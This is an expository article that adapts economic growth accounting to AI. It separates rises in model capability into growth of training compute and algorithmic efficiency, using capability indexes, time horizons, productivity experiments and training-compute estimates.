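# Growth accounting for AI capability: separating input growth from productivity

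## Growth accounting and how it carries over to AI

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output into the contributions of measured inputs and an unexplained remainder. Economists developed it in the mid-twentieth century to study why national economies grow. A country can produce more because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of the ones it has, and growth accounting quantifies each part. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, and its growth rate is the remainder.

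AI raises a similar question. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, usually train each generation with more computing power and better methods than the last. A rising test score does not show how much each contributed. The split affects how long progress could continue, because more computing power requires chips, electricity and money, while a better method costs little to reuse once found. Growth accounting for AI capability treats the models' capability as the output. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) instead examines how far AI raises productivity in the wider economy.

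### Solow's equation

Economists had split output growth into inputs and a remainder since the early 1940s. Robert Solow derived the split from economic theory in 1957, in "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function". His starting point was a production function, a formula for the output that an economy can make from given amounts of inputs:

Y = B × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is hours of labour. The function F turns the two inputs into output, and the multiplier B stands for everything else that raises the output from the same inputs. Solow called this multiplier A, but economists of AI use A for algorithmic efficiency, so this section uses B.

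Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln Y = ln B + ln F(K, L). The next step is to ask how each side changes over time. The rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate, so the left side becomes gY, the growth rate of output. F changes only because K and L change, and the chain rule of calculus gives one term for each:

gY = gB + εK × gK + εL × gL

The two multipliers εK and εL are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Statisticians can observe the growth of output, capital and labour. Nobody observes gB, so the accountant finds it by subtraction:

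gB = gY − εK × gK − εL × gL

Suppose that output grows by 3 percent a year, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, with elasticities of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Capital then contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points and labour 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. Together, inputs account for 1.9 of the 3 points, leaving a remainder of 1.1. With elasticities of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the same growth rates leave a remainder of 0.8. The accuracy of the remainder therefore depends on the elasticities as well as on the output and input data.

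The equation also has a version per hour of work, which Solow used. If the elasticities add up to one, subtracting labour growth from both sides gives

gY − gL = gB + εK × (gK − gL)

In the example, output per hour grows by 2 percent, of which additional capital per hour explains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points. The remainder is still 1.1 points, but that is 55 percent of the growth in output per hour, compared with 37 percent of the growth in total output. Anyone reporting the share of growth that productivity explains therefore needs to specify which measure of growth they are using.

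### Where the elasticities come from

Solow could take the elasticities from income shares in the national accounts instead of estimating them statistically. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of lecture notes, lists the two assumptions this requires. The first is that each input earns its marginal product, so an hour of labour earns what the last hour adds to output. Competition brings this about, because a firm keeps hiring as long as another hour brings in more than the wage. The second is constant returns to scale, under which doubling every input exactly doubles output. Given both, an input's share of total income equals its elasticity, since the share is the input's price times its quantity, divided by the value of output. If wages and salaries take 70 percent of national income, the accountant sets labour's elasticity at 0.7 and capital's at 0.3.

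Neither assumption holds exactly in real economies. A firm with monopoly power pays workers less than the market value of what their last hour adds, so labour's income share understates its elasticity. Under increasing returns, the true elasticities add up to more than one, but income shares always add up to one, so the excess ends up in the remainder. The economist Edward Denison acknowledged in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969) that his own accounts classified gains from economies of scale as productivity because their input weights summed to 100 percent.

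### How large the remainder is, and why economists disagreed

Solow applied his equation to US data from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. He attributed about one-eighth of the increase to additional capital per hour, which left the other seven-eighths as the remainder.

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, had reached a similar result a year earlier over a longer period. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, net national product per head approximately quadrupled. He combined hours of work and capital into one index, weighted three to one to approximate the incomes of labour and property in 1929, and found that inputs per head had risen by only about 14 percent. Output per unit of input had therefore risen by some 250 percent. When he weighted the inputs by their relative importance in the 1870s instead, inputs rose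 by 44 percent and productivity by 175 percent, so productivity still accounted for most of the growth.

Economists knew little about why productivity rises, so Abramovitz treated its importance as "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth rather than as a discovery about technology. He also thought the calculation overstated the remainder, because the conventional definition of capital left out spending on health, education and research, which also raises future output. The definition covered only land, buildings, equipment, inventories and foreign claims. Griliches (1998) recalled in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that the pioneers of the subject found their large residuals embarrassing.

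Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, made the suspicion of undercounting testable. They hypothesized that total factor productivity would show negligible growth if economists measured outputs and inputs accurately. They began with a conventional account of the US private domestic economy for 1945–65 and corrected measurement errors one kind at a time.

| Correction, each added to those above it | Remainder, percent a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
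|---|---|---|
| None (conventional account) | 1.60 | 52% |
| Combine types of output and input with up-to-date value weights | 1.49 | 54% |
| Deflate investment with better price indexes | 1.41 | 61% |
| Count the use of labour and machines, and not just their stock | 0.96 | 72% |
| Weight each type of capital by the cost of using it for a year | 0.58 | 83% |
| Weight hours of work by the wages of workers with different schooling | 0.10 | 97% |

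The correction for investment prices shows how such an error arises. Official price indexes for most buildings tracked the cost of construction inputs, which rose faster than the price of finished buildings. Dividing investment spending by an index that rises too fast understates the quantity of new capital, so the growth that this capital produced is counted as productivity. The utilisation correction rested on weaker evidence. Jorgenson and Griliches inferred how intensively American businesses used their capital from data on the use of electric motors in manufacturing, and assumed the same trend held for every kind of capital in every sector.

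Denison criticised the result two years later. He estimated the remainder at 1.37 percentage points a year for 1950–62, compared with 0.30 from Jorgenson and Griliches' figures. Their remainder also depended heavily on the starting year. It was 0.10 for 1945–65 but 0.74 for 1948–65, and Denison argued that the removal of wartime price controls made the years before 1948 unfit for measuring a trend. He traced the largest part of the disagreement to the utilisation correction. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2021), Jorgenson and Griliches later revised their study and assigned productivity a much larger role.

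Their method outlasted the estimate of 0.10, and the US government now publishes an account descended from that method. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) divides output growth of 2.33 percent a year into 1.10 percentage points from capital, 0.58 from labour and 0.65 from total factor productivity. Productivity thus accounts for a little over a quarter of growth, far below Solow's seven-eighths, though the two figures cover different periods and Solow's is a share of growth in output per hour rather than total output. The modern account also counts software and research and development as capital, which partly answers Abramovitz's complaint.

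Jorgenson and Griliches argued that knowledge, like other capital, accumulates at a cost, and that a growth account should count that cost as an input. They did not conclude that new knowledge was unimportant. How to account for the cost of knowledge is also an issue in AI, where a large part of spending goes to research.

### What AI lacks

Income shares are of little help in accounting for AI capability. A test score has no market price, so there is no income from capability to divide among the inputs. Developers earn revenue, but it depends on competition, marketing and the cost of serving customers as well as the model's capability, and investors pay for much of today's research in the hope of sales years from now.

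Competitive pricing is doubtful on the input side too. Few firms sell the most advanced chips. Inside a company, managers ration computing time among research teams without a market price. A better training method may have no price if rivals can read about it and copy it. Constant returns to scale also fail for methods, because a company can use a discovery in every later training run. If it doubles its computers, it does not have to make its past discoveries again.

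Even the spending shares are mostly secret. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name the share of research spending that goes to each input as one of the biggest unknowns in the field. Anyone doing growth accounting for AI therefore has to estimate each input's contribution directly, or use cost shares with much weaker justification than Solow had.

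### Compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

A developer trains a model by running it on large amounts of text or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Training compute, written T, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an input to a model roughly as capital and labour are inputs to an economy, but conveniently it has a single physical unit.

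A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, for example a few hundred mathematics problems with known solutions. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of its tasks. Researchers therefore also build capability indexes, which combine results on many benchmarks into a single score, C, for each model. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, but caution that all the common measures have flaws.

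Scaling laws are empirical regularities that connect compute to performance. When developers keep their methods the same and train larger models on more data, prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Over a wide range, multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the avoidable part of the error by about the same proportion, so going from 1 to 10 units of compute cuts it by about the same proportion as going from 10 to 100. This is why analysts work with the logarithm of compute. Expecting a capability index to rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute requires a further assumption, since scaling laws in their basic form describe prediction error, not benchmark scores.

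Better methods shift the curve, so a developer can reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures this shift as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, relative to a base year. If a model that once took 100 units of compute now takes 25, A has risen from 1 to 4. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version of the measure based on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year on average. They add that a fuller measure would cover abilities beyond prediction and allow for gains that depend on the scale of training.

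Effective compute is the product A × T. When A is 4, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has the same effective compute as a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with base-year methods.

### Two accounts

These quantities fit together in one equation:

C = k × ln(A × T) + constant

The compute slope, k, is the number of index points gained when training compute rises by one natural-log unit (about 2.7 times) while methods stay the same. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the yearly growth of C is k × (gA + gT), with gA and gT as logarithmic growth rates. On this scale a doubling is 0.69 and a fourfold rise about 1.4. Rearranging gives the counterpart of Solow's subtraction:

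gA = (yearly growth of C) / k − gT

This equation is the capability account. It converts the rise in the index into the growth of effective compute that would produce it, then subtracts the growth of training compute. The remainder is the efficiency residual. The slope k plays the same role as the elasticities in Solow's equation. No income share can substitute for k, so researchers have to estimate it from models that differ in compute but share their methods. The equation also keeps one of Solow's simplifications. His multiplier B raises output in the same proportion whatever the amounts of capital and labour, and A likewise multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large training runs.

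The name "algorithmic efficiency" can mislead, as "technical progress" misled Solow's readers. The residual contains every unmeasured cause of higher scores, which may include better training data or extra computation when the model answers. It also contains any errors in k and T.

The capability account does not include researchers as an input. If a company doubled its research staff, the account would show only any resulting rise in A. The research account treats the growth of A as the output to explain. Its input is research effort, R, a weighted index of human labour, experimental compute (the compute for research runs that do not produce a released model) and the compute that runs AI research assistants. Research productivity is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency per unit of research effort, gA / R. Cunningham and colleagues' model has the same two stages. Algorithmic efficiency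 and training compute produce capabilities, and human labour and AI capabilities produce improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The stages form a loop because a more capable model can help with the research behind its successor.

A small example shows how much the two meanings of productivity can differ. All its numbers, including the slope k = 6, are illustrative.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
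| Rise in the capability index, points | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| Growth of training compute, gT | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Efficiency residual, gA | 12.0/6 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 13.8/6 − 1.4 = 0.9 |
| Research effort, R | 100 | 200 |
| Research productivity, gA / R | 0.0060 | 0.0045 |

In the capability account, training compute contributes 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 points in both years, while algorithmic efficiency contributes 3.6 points in year 1 and 5.4 in year 2, so productivity growth rises by half. In the research account, productivity falls by a quarter, because research effort doubled while efficiency growth rose only by half. A faster rise in algorithmic efficiency therefore does not show that a company's researchers find improvements more easily, and evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not imply that models improve more slowly.

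Adding research effort to training compute as another term in the capability account would count the same improvement twice, because research effort acts on capability through productivity, A.

A third ratio, the return to research (gA / gR), is useful when research effort grows every year. It is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose gA stays at 0.6 while effort doubles every year, so gR is 0.69. The efficiency residual is then constant, research productivity halves each year, and the return to research stays at 0.87. Older industries show a milder form of this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady technical progress has required ever more research in fields as different as agriculture and semiconductors.

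## Choosing the measure of capability

The capability account starts from the yearly growth of C, so an analyst first has to decide what C measures. The main candidates are a model's prediction error, its score on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of the tasks it can complete, and the time it saves its users. A usable measure has to separate weak models from strong ones across several years of progress and come from data other than the account's compute and efficiency figures.

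### Prediction error and single benchmarks

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task, which researchers usually measure on text outside the training data. Scaling laws describe loss directly, so an analyst who uses it avoids the further assumption that a capability index needs. No model could predict every next word, so loss has a floor, but models approach it gradually instead of hitting a sudden limit, and the differences between them shrink as they get closer.

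Pretraining loss misses the gains from later training, in which developers teach a model to answer questions, reason step by step and use software. Developers also rarely publish the loss of their frontier models, and two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same test text. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* contrasts loss with context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Loss fell fairly steadily, while context length grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose dramatically, so the two measures would give very different rates of progress.

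A benchmark tests the finished model, including whatever it learned after pretraining, but a percentage score makes a poor C because it cannot rise above 100. Analysts can remove that limit by converting the score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). One unit of log-odds separates 50 percent from 73 percent, and also 90 percent from 96. But the conversion adds no information. On a 200-question test, the unit between 99.0 and 99.6 percent is little more than one question, so a few errors in the answer key can outweigh it. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Most growth accounts need a measure that lasts longer.

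The choice of performance level also affects the measured rate of progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites work on image recognition in which the estimated time for compute requirements to halve varied by up to a factor of ten, depending on the target accuracy.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

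score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent. If there is only one benchmark, and D is set to 0 and α to 1, then C is the log-odds of the score.

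The slope determines how quickly scores change around that midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual problems and has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. A steep benchmark separates similar models well but becomes uninformative sooner.

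The 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark, so the equation relies on overlaps to compare models that took different tests. An old model and a new one may share no benchmark, but a third model may have taken tests from both periods. Its scores show how much harder the newer test is, which places all three models on one scale. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to keep these overlaps dense. They used no data on release dates or training compute, so any relation between the index and compute reflects the models rather than the fitting.

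The equation has 255 unknowns: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The scores can determine only 253 of them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and therefore every predicted score. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore fix neither the zero nor the unit of the index. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the current index, Epoch AI instead assigns 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Because these two values are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the margin for every other model describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

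The curvature of the index also depends partly on which function is fitted to the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the sigmoid, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but benchmark scores alone give only limited support for this.

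### What a single number leaves out

A single capability score predicts most benchmark results reasonably well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual results across benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models exceeded their predictions while several Claude models fell short. A company that moves effort from images to coding could therefore raise or lower its models' capability scores without changing their overall ability.

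The choice of benchmarks determines how much weight each skill gets. Ho and colleagues believe their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Their estimate of the growth rate is still fairly stable across different selections. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on the scale anchored to WinoGrande, and when the team dropped a random group of benchmarks in each of 100 runs, 95 percent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

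Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the index separately to benchmarks that leading companies report in their own publications and to benchmarks that they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or just over a fifth of a year of progress, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced gaps of similar size.

The index has no maximum, but it needs tests that the best models partly fail. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models have scored well on them yet. Scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds results and refits the equation, so an account should take all its index values from one edition.

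### Task time horizon

The time horizon measures capability in a familiar unit, human working time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares models' results on tasks, mostly in software, with the time people need for the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Unlike the index, the time horizon has a natural zero, so it is meaningful to say that it doubled.

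A model's time horizon still depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how earlier results changed when METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The measure saturates when a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks. To extend it, METR must find longer tasks and establish how long people take to complete them. The horizon also omits most work outside software and any difference in quality between successful answers.

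Ho and colleagues tested how closely the horizon and the index agree. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60 percent of the models with both measures, and used the rest to check it. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. The log-odds of GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, gave 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The index thus predicts the horizon better than most single tests do. An R² of 0.85 also leaves real disagreement about individual models, which an account based on only a few of them would inherit.

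### What a change of scale alters

Because the zero and unit of the index are arbitrary, its percentage growth rate is not meaningful. On the scale anchored to WinoGrande, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a rise of 66 percent. Rescaling the index so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 gives GPT-4 a score of 125, and the same improvement becomes 20 percent. Comparisons of differences do not depend on the choice of scale, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at its high reasoning setting, lies 53 percent of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on both.

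Contribution shares are ratios of differences, so rescaling or shifting the index doesn't change them either. In year 1 of the previous section's example, the index rose by 12 points, of which training compute contributed 8.4, or 70 percent. If the analyst doubles every score and then adds 100, the index rises by 24 points, the slope k goes from 6 to 12, and compute contributes 16.8 points, still 70 percent.

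This result does not hold under a curved rescaling. Assume for illustration that the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute. In the same year, with gT = 1.4 and gA = 0.6, a horizon of 10 minutes becomes 73.9 minutes. How the additional 63.9 minutes are split between the two causes depends on which one the analyst applies first.

| Order of calculation | Minutes from compute | Minutes from algorithms | Compute's share |
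|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30.6 | 33.3 | 48% |
| Algorithms first | 55.7 | 8.2 | 87% |

Neither order is more correct, because the two causes multiply each other on this scale and part of the gain belongs to both. Over a very short period the split would still be 70 to 30, since a curve is almost straight over a small step, but accounts usually cover a year or more. Taking the logarithm of the horizon restores that split, because it makes the output linear in the logarithm of effective compute.

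The efficiency residual is more robust when the analyst finds it by matching models, which means estimating how much compute the base-year methods would need to match a new model's capability. The numbers below are again illustrative.

| | Training compute, units | Index | Horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year methods | 1 | 120 | 5 |
| Base-year methods | 2 | 124 | 10 |
| Base-year methods | 4 | 128 | 20 |
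| Base-year methods | 8 | 132 | 40 |
| New methods | 2 | 132 | 40 |

The new model matches the base-year model that used 8 units, but it used only 2, so A has risen from 1 to 4. The index and the horizon give the same answer, as would any other scale on which a more capable model always scores higher, because relabelling the scores does not change which two models are equal. A saturated benchmark is not such a scale. If the base-year models that used 4 and 8 units both score 100 percent, the analyst cannot tell which of them the new model matches.

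The shortcut formula, gA = (yearly growth of C) / k − gT, lacks this protection because it assumes one slope for the whole range. Applied to the minutes in the table, it greatly overstates the efficiency gain. Doubling compute from 1 to 2 units adds 5 minutes to the horizon. At that rate, the new model's 30-minute lead over the base-year model with the same compute would equal six doublings, or a 64-fold gain in efficiency, when the actual gain is fourfold.

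Matching also requires capability to depend only on the product A × T. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes two ways to compare the algorithms of 2020 and 2024. One is how much more compute the 2020 algorithms need to match 2024 performance, and the other is how much less the 2024 algorithms need to match 2020 performance. The two ratios are equal if A multiplies compute equally at every scale. If new methods help more in large training runs, the ratios differ, and changing the scale of C cannot make them equal. Matching can also give different residuals for measures that rank models differently. For example, a model that matches an older one in coding may fall short of it in reading images.

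The same ambiguity affects claims that progress is speeding up. The next table shows an illustrative path that starts from GPT-4's measured score of 1.60 and rises by the measured trend of 0.55 units each year. It converts the resulting scores with Ho and colleagues' formula.

| Year | Index | Gain in index | Horizon, minutes | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 | 25 |
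| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 218 | 189 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 1,657 | 1,439 |

The index rises steadily, but the yearly gain in minutes grows more than sevenfold each year. On a benchmark, steady progress can look like a slowdown. With ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, five-point steps on the current index from 145 to 160 give expected scores of about 48, 72, 88 and 96 percent. The capability account avoids this ambiguity about whether progress is accelerating by measuring progress in effective compute, so that it accelerates when gA + gT rises. The 2024 break in the index trend needs to be measured in effective compute too before it counts as evidence of faster algorithmic progress.

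### Human time saved

All the measures so far describe a model working alone, but an economist may care more about what people achieve with it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured this in a randomised experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant had access to one of 13 language models or, in the control group, to none. They worked on tasks from their own profession, such as revising a report or analysing the results of a product test, and averaged about 26 minutes per task. Each task paid $15, with a further $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

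Merali's split resembles the capability account, with the fall in the logarithm of task time as the output. Each month later that a model was released was associated with a fall of 0.0069 in log time, or 0.083 a year. In a separate regression, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a fall of 0.0608. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year among these models, or 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so compute contributed about 0.79 × 0.0608 = 0.048. Merali attributes the remainder, 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035, to algorithmic progress, a category that also includes users learning to work with the models.

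By these figures, compute accounts for 58 percent of the total and the remainder for 42 percent. Merali states that split in the discussion, but the abstract gives 56 and 44 percent. The difference may come from the regression without background controls, where the monthly fall is slightly larger, at 0.0071, and compute's share would be 56 percent. In terms of the capability account, the figures imply that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.8-fold a year.

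The choice between 56 and 58 percent matters little compared with the statistical uncertainty. The compute slope has a standard error of 0.0593, almost as large as the slope. A 95 percent interval for compute's yearly contribution runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, which includes both zero and values larger than the entire fall in task time.

The two regressions also cover different people. The yearly trend includes the control group, which Merali enters as though it had used a model released in November 2022, so the trend mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of a newer one. The compute regression covers only participants with AI and leaves out release dates. Because newer models tend to use more compute, its slope may include some of the gains from better methods. Including the control group can distort the total, and leaving out release dates can inflate compute's share of it,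 so the remainder is a weak estimate of algorithmic progress.

Time saved also misses model abilities that don't show up in users' work. Merali had graders mark the models' unaided answers to the analytical and writing tasks. The average grade rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. Participants who used AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models often handed in worse work than the model produced alone. Time saved would also level off once reading the task and checking the answer took up most of the remaining time, even if models kept improving. Participants had only a chat window with limited tools, so the results may understate the time models save on tasks that involve several programs.

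### Why quality-adjusted AI output would make the account circular

Another economic measure is the total amount of AI that a country produces. Korinek and McKelvey estimate it for the United States in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), adjusting for quality as statistical agencies do when a new computer outperforms an old one at the same price. They assume that half of all AI computing power goes to research and training. To convert that half into quality-adjusted output, they use the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024) that the compute needed for a given performance falls by about 65 percent a year.

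That adjustment suits Korinek and McKelvey's purpose of tracking the size of the AI economy, but it makes the training series unsuitable as the output of a growth account. In 2024 their quality-adjusted training output grew 8.82-fold and physical compute grew 3.12-fold. Dividing out the growth of compute leaves 8.82 / 3.12 = 2.83, equivalent to a 65 percent fall in the compute needed for a given performance. They assumed this figure when they built the series. If they had assumed no algorithmic progress, the ratio would have been 1. The calculation cannot test the assumption, because their output is A × T by construction.

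Korinek and McKelvey use market prices to adjust for quality in the other half, the computing power that runs finished models for users. Allowing for longer answers, they find that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 94 percent a year. This is separate evidence, but it concerns the cost of running models and combines the effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. They must also assume that providers' profit margins stayed roughly constant. Even with perfect price data, this measure of output would rise whenever a company ran more copies of an unchanged model, which adds nothing to C.

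## Counting the inputs to a trained model, including those usually missed

Any error in measuring the growth of training compute, gT, becomes an error in the efficiency residual. Developers rarely publish the training compute of closed models, which they offer as a service without releasing the weights, so analysts have to estimate it. They also have to decide which computation counts as training and how to count inputs that are not computation, such as purchased data.

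### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. (The parameters are essentially the weights that training adjusts.) Working out how to adjust them takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total:

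T ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula includes only their active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

T ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second and a utilisation of 30 percent, which gives a training total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

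For many closed models neither method works, because the developer discloses too little. Epoch AI sometimes infers compute for these models from their benchmark scores, using the relation between the two in models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Its figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from this method. They are unusable in a growth account, because an analyst would be explaining benchmark scores with compute figures derived from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such work.

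The database labels each entry by how uncertain it is. The 90 percent interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. GPT-4 is labeled "speculative", so the top of its interval is almost a thousand times the bottom.

Outsiders know even less about the closed models of 2026. The latest entries in Epoch AI's table of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP date from mid-2025, and the table gives no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving users, but not how much went into any one model. Guesses about individual models start from the hardware they probably run on. A reader commenting on *My picture of the present in AI* reasons from the memory of the chips available to Anthropic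 that its Mythos model might have 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active. Even if that is right, the formula also requires the number of tokens.

### The omitted-input rule

Analysts often know that they have left something out of T without knowing how large it is. What matters for a growth account is whether its share is changing. Let s be the share of true training compute that the analyst leaves out, so that measured compute is (1 − s) × T. If the share moves from s₀ to s₁ over a period, and all growth rates refer to the whole period, then

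measured growth of T = gT + ln((1 − s₁) / (1 − s₀))

measured gA = gA + ln((1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁))

When the share stays the same, the last term is zero. An omitted input therefore makes the residual too large only if it grows faster than the counted inputs. If it grows more slowly, the residual is too small. If it grows at the same rate, the level of T is too low in every year, but its growth is correct.

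Reinforcement learning is an example. A model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning rises from 2 to 50 percent of a model's training compute while pretraining compute grows tenfold, and that the capability index implies a 60-fold rise in effective compute.

| | Start | End | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
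| Pretraining compute | 98 | 980 | 10 |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 2 | 980 | 490 |
| All training compute | 100 | 1,960 | 19.6 |
| Efficiency, counting pretraining alone | | | 60/10 = 6.0 |
| Efficiency, counting all training | | | 60/19.6 = 3.06 |

Counting pretraining alone understates compute growth by a factor of 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96 and overstates efficiency growth by the same factor. If the shift took two years, the overstatement is a factor of 1.4 a year. It ends when reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising, because pretraining and total compute then grow at the same rate. An analyst who omits reinforcement learning would therefore see algorithmic progress speed up and then slow down, even if efficiency had grown steadily.

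The calculation treats an operation in reinforcement learning as worth the same as one in pretraining, which is a convention. At least both are in FLOP, so the analyst can add them. Purchased data has no such common unit and needs a term of its own:

C = k × ln(A × T × D^δ) + constant

D is an index of data quality, and δ is the percentage increase in compute that would raise capability as much as a one percent rise in D. Leaving D out adds δ × gD to the residual whenever data improves, however slowly. How fast data improves relative to compute matters only if the two improved in step among the models that the analyst used to estimate k. In that case, the slope fitted to those models already includes the effect of better data, so data that keeps pace with compute doesn't inflate the residual.

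### Post-training compute

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's database records the compute for fine-tuning (adjusting a pretrained model) in a separate column, so an analyst who downloads only the main training-compute column will miss that compute.

That omission was probably harmless while post-training used little compute, but OpenAI's GPT-5 suggests that post-training's share of training compute has risen. According to a summary in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 and put more of its effort into post-training, so the total compute came out below that of GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's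 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

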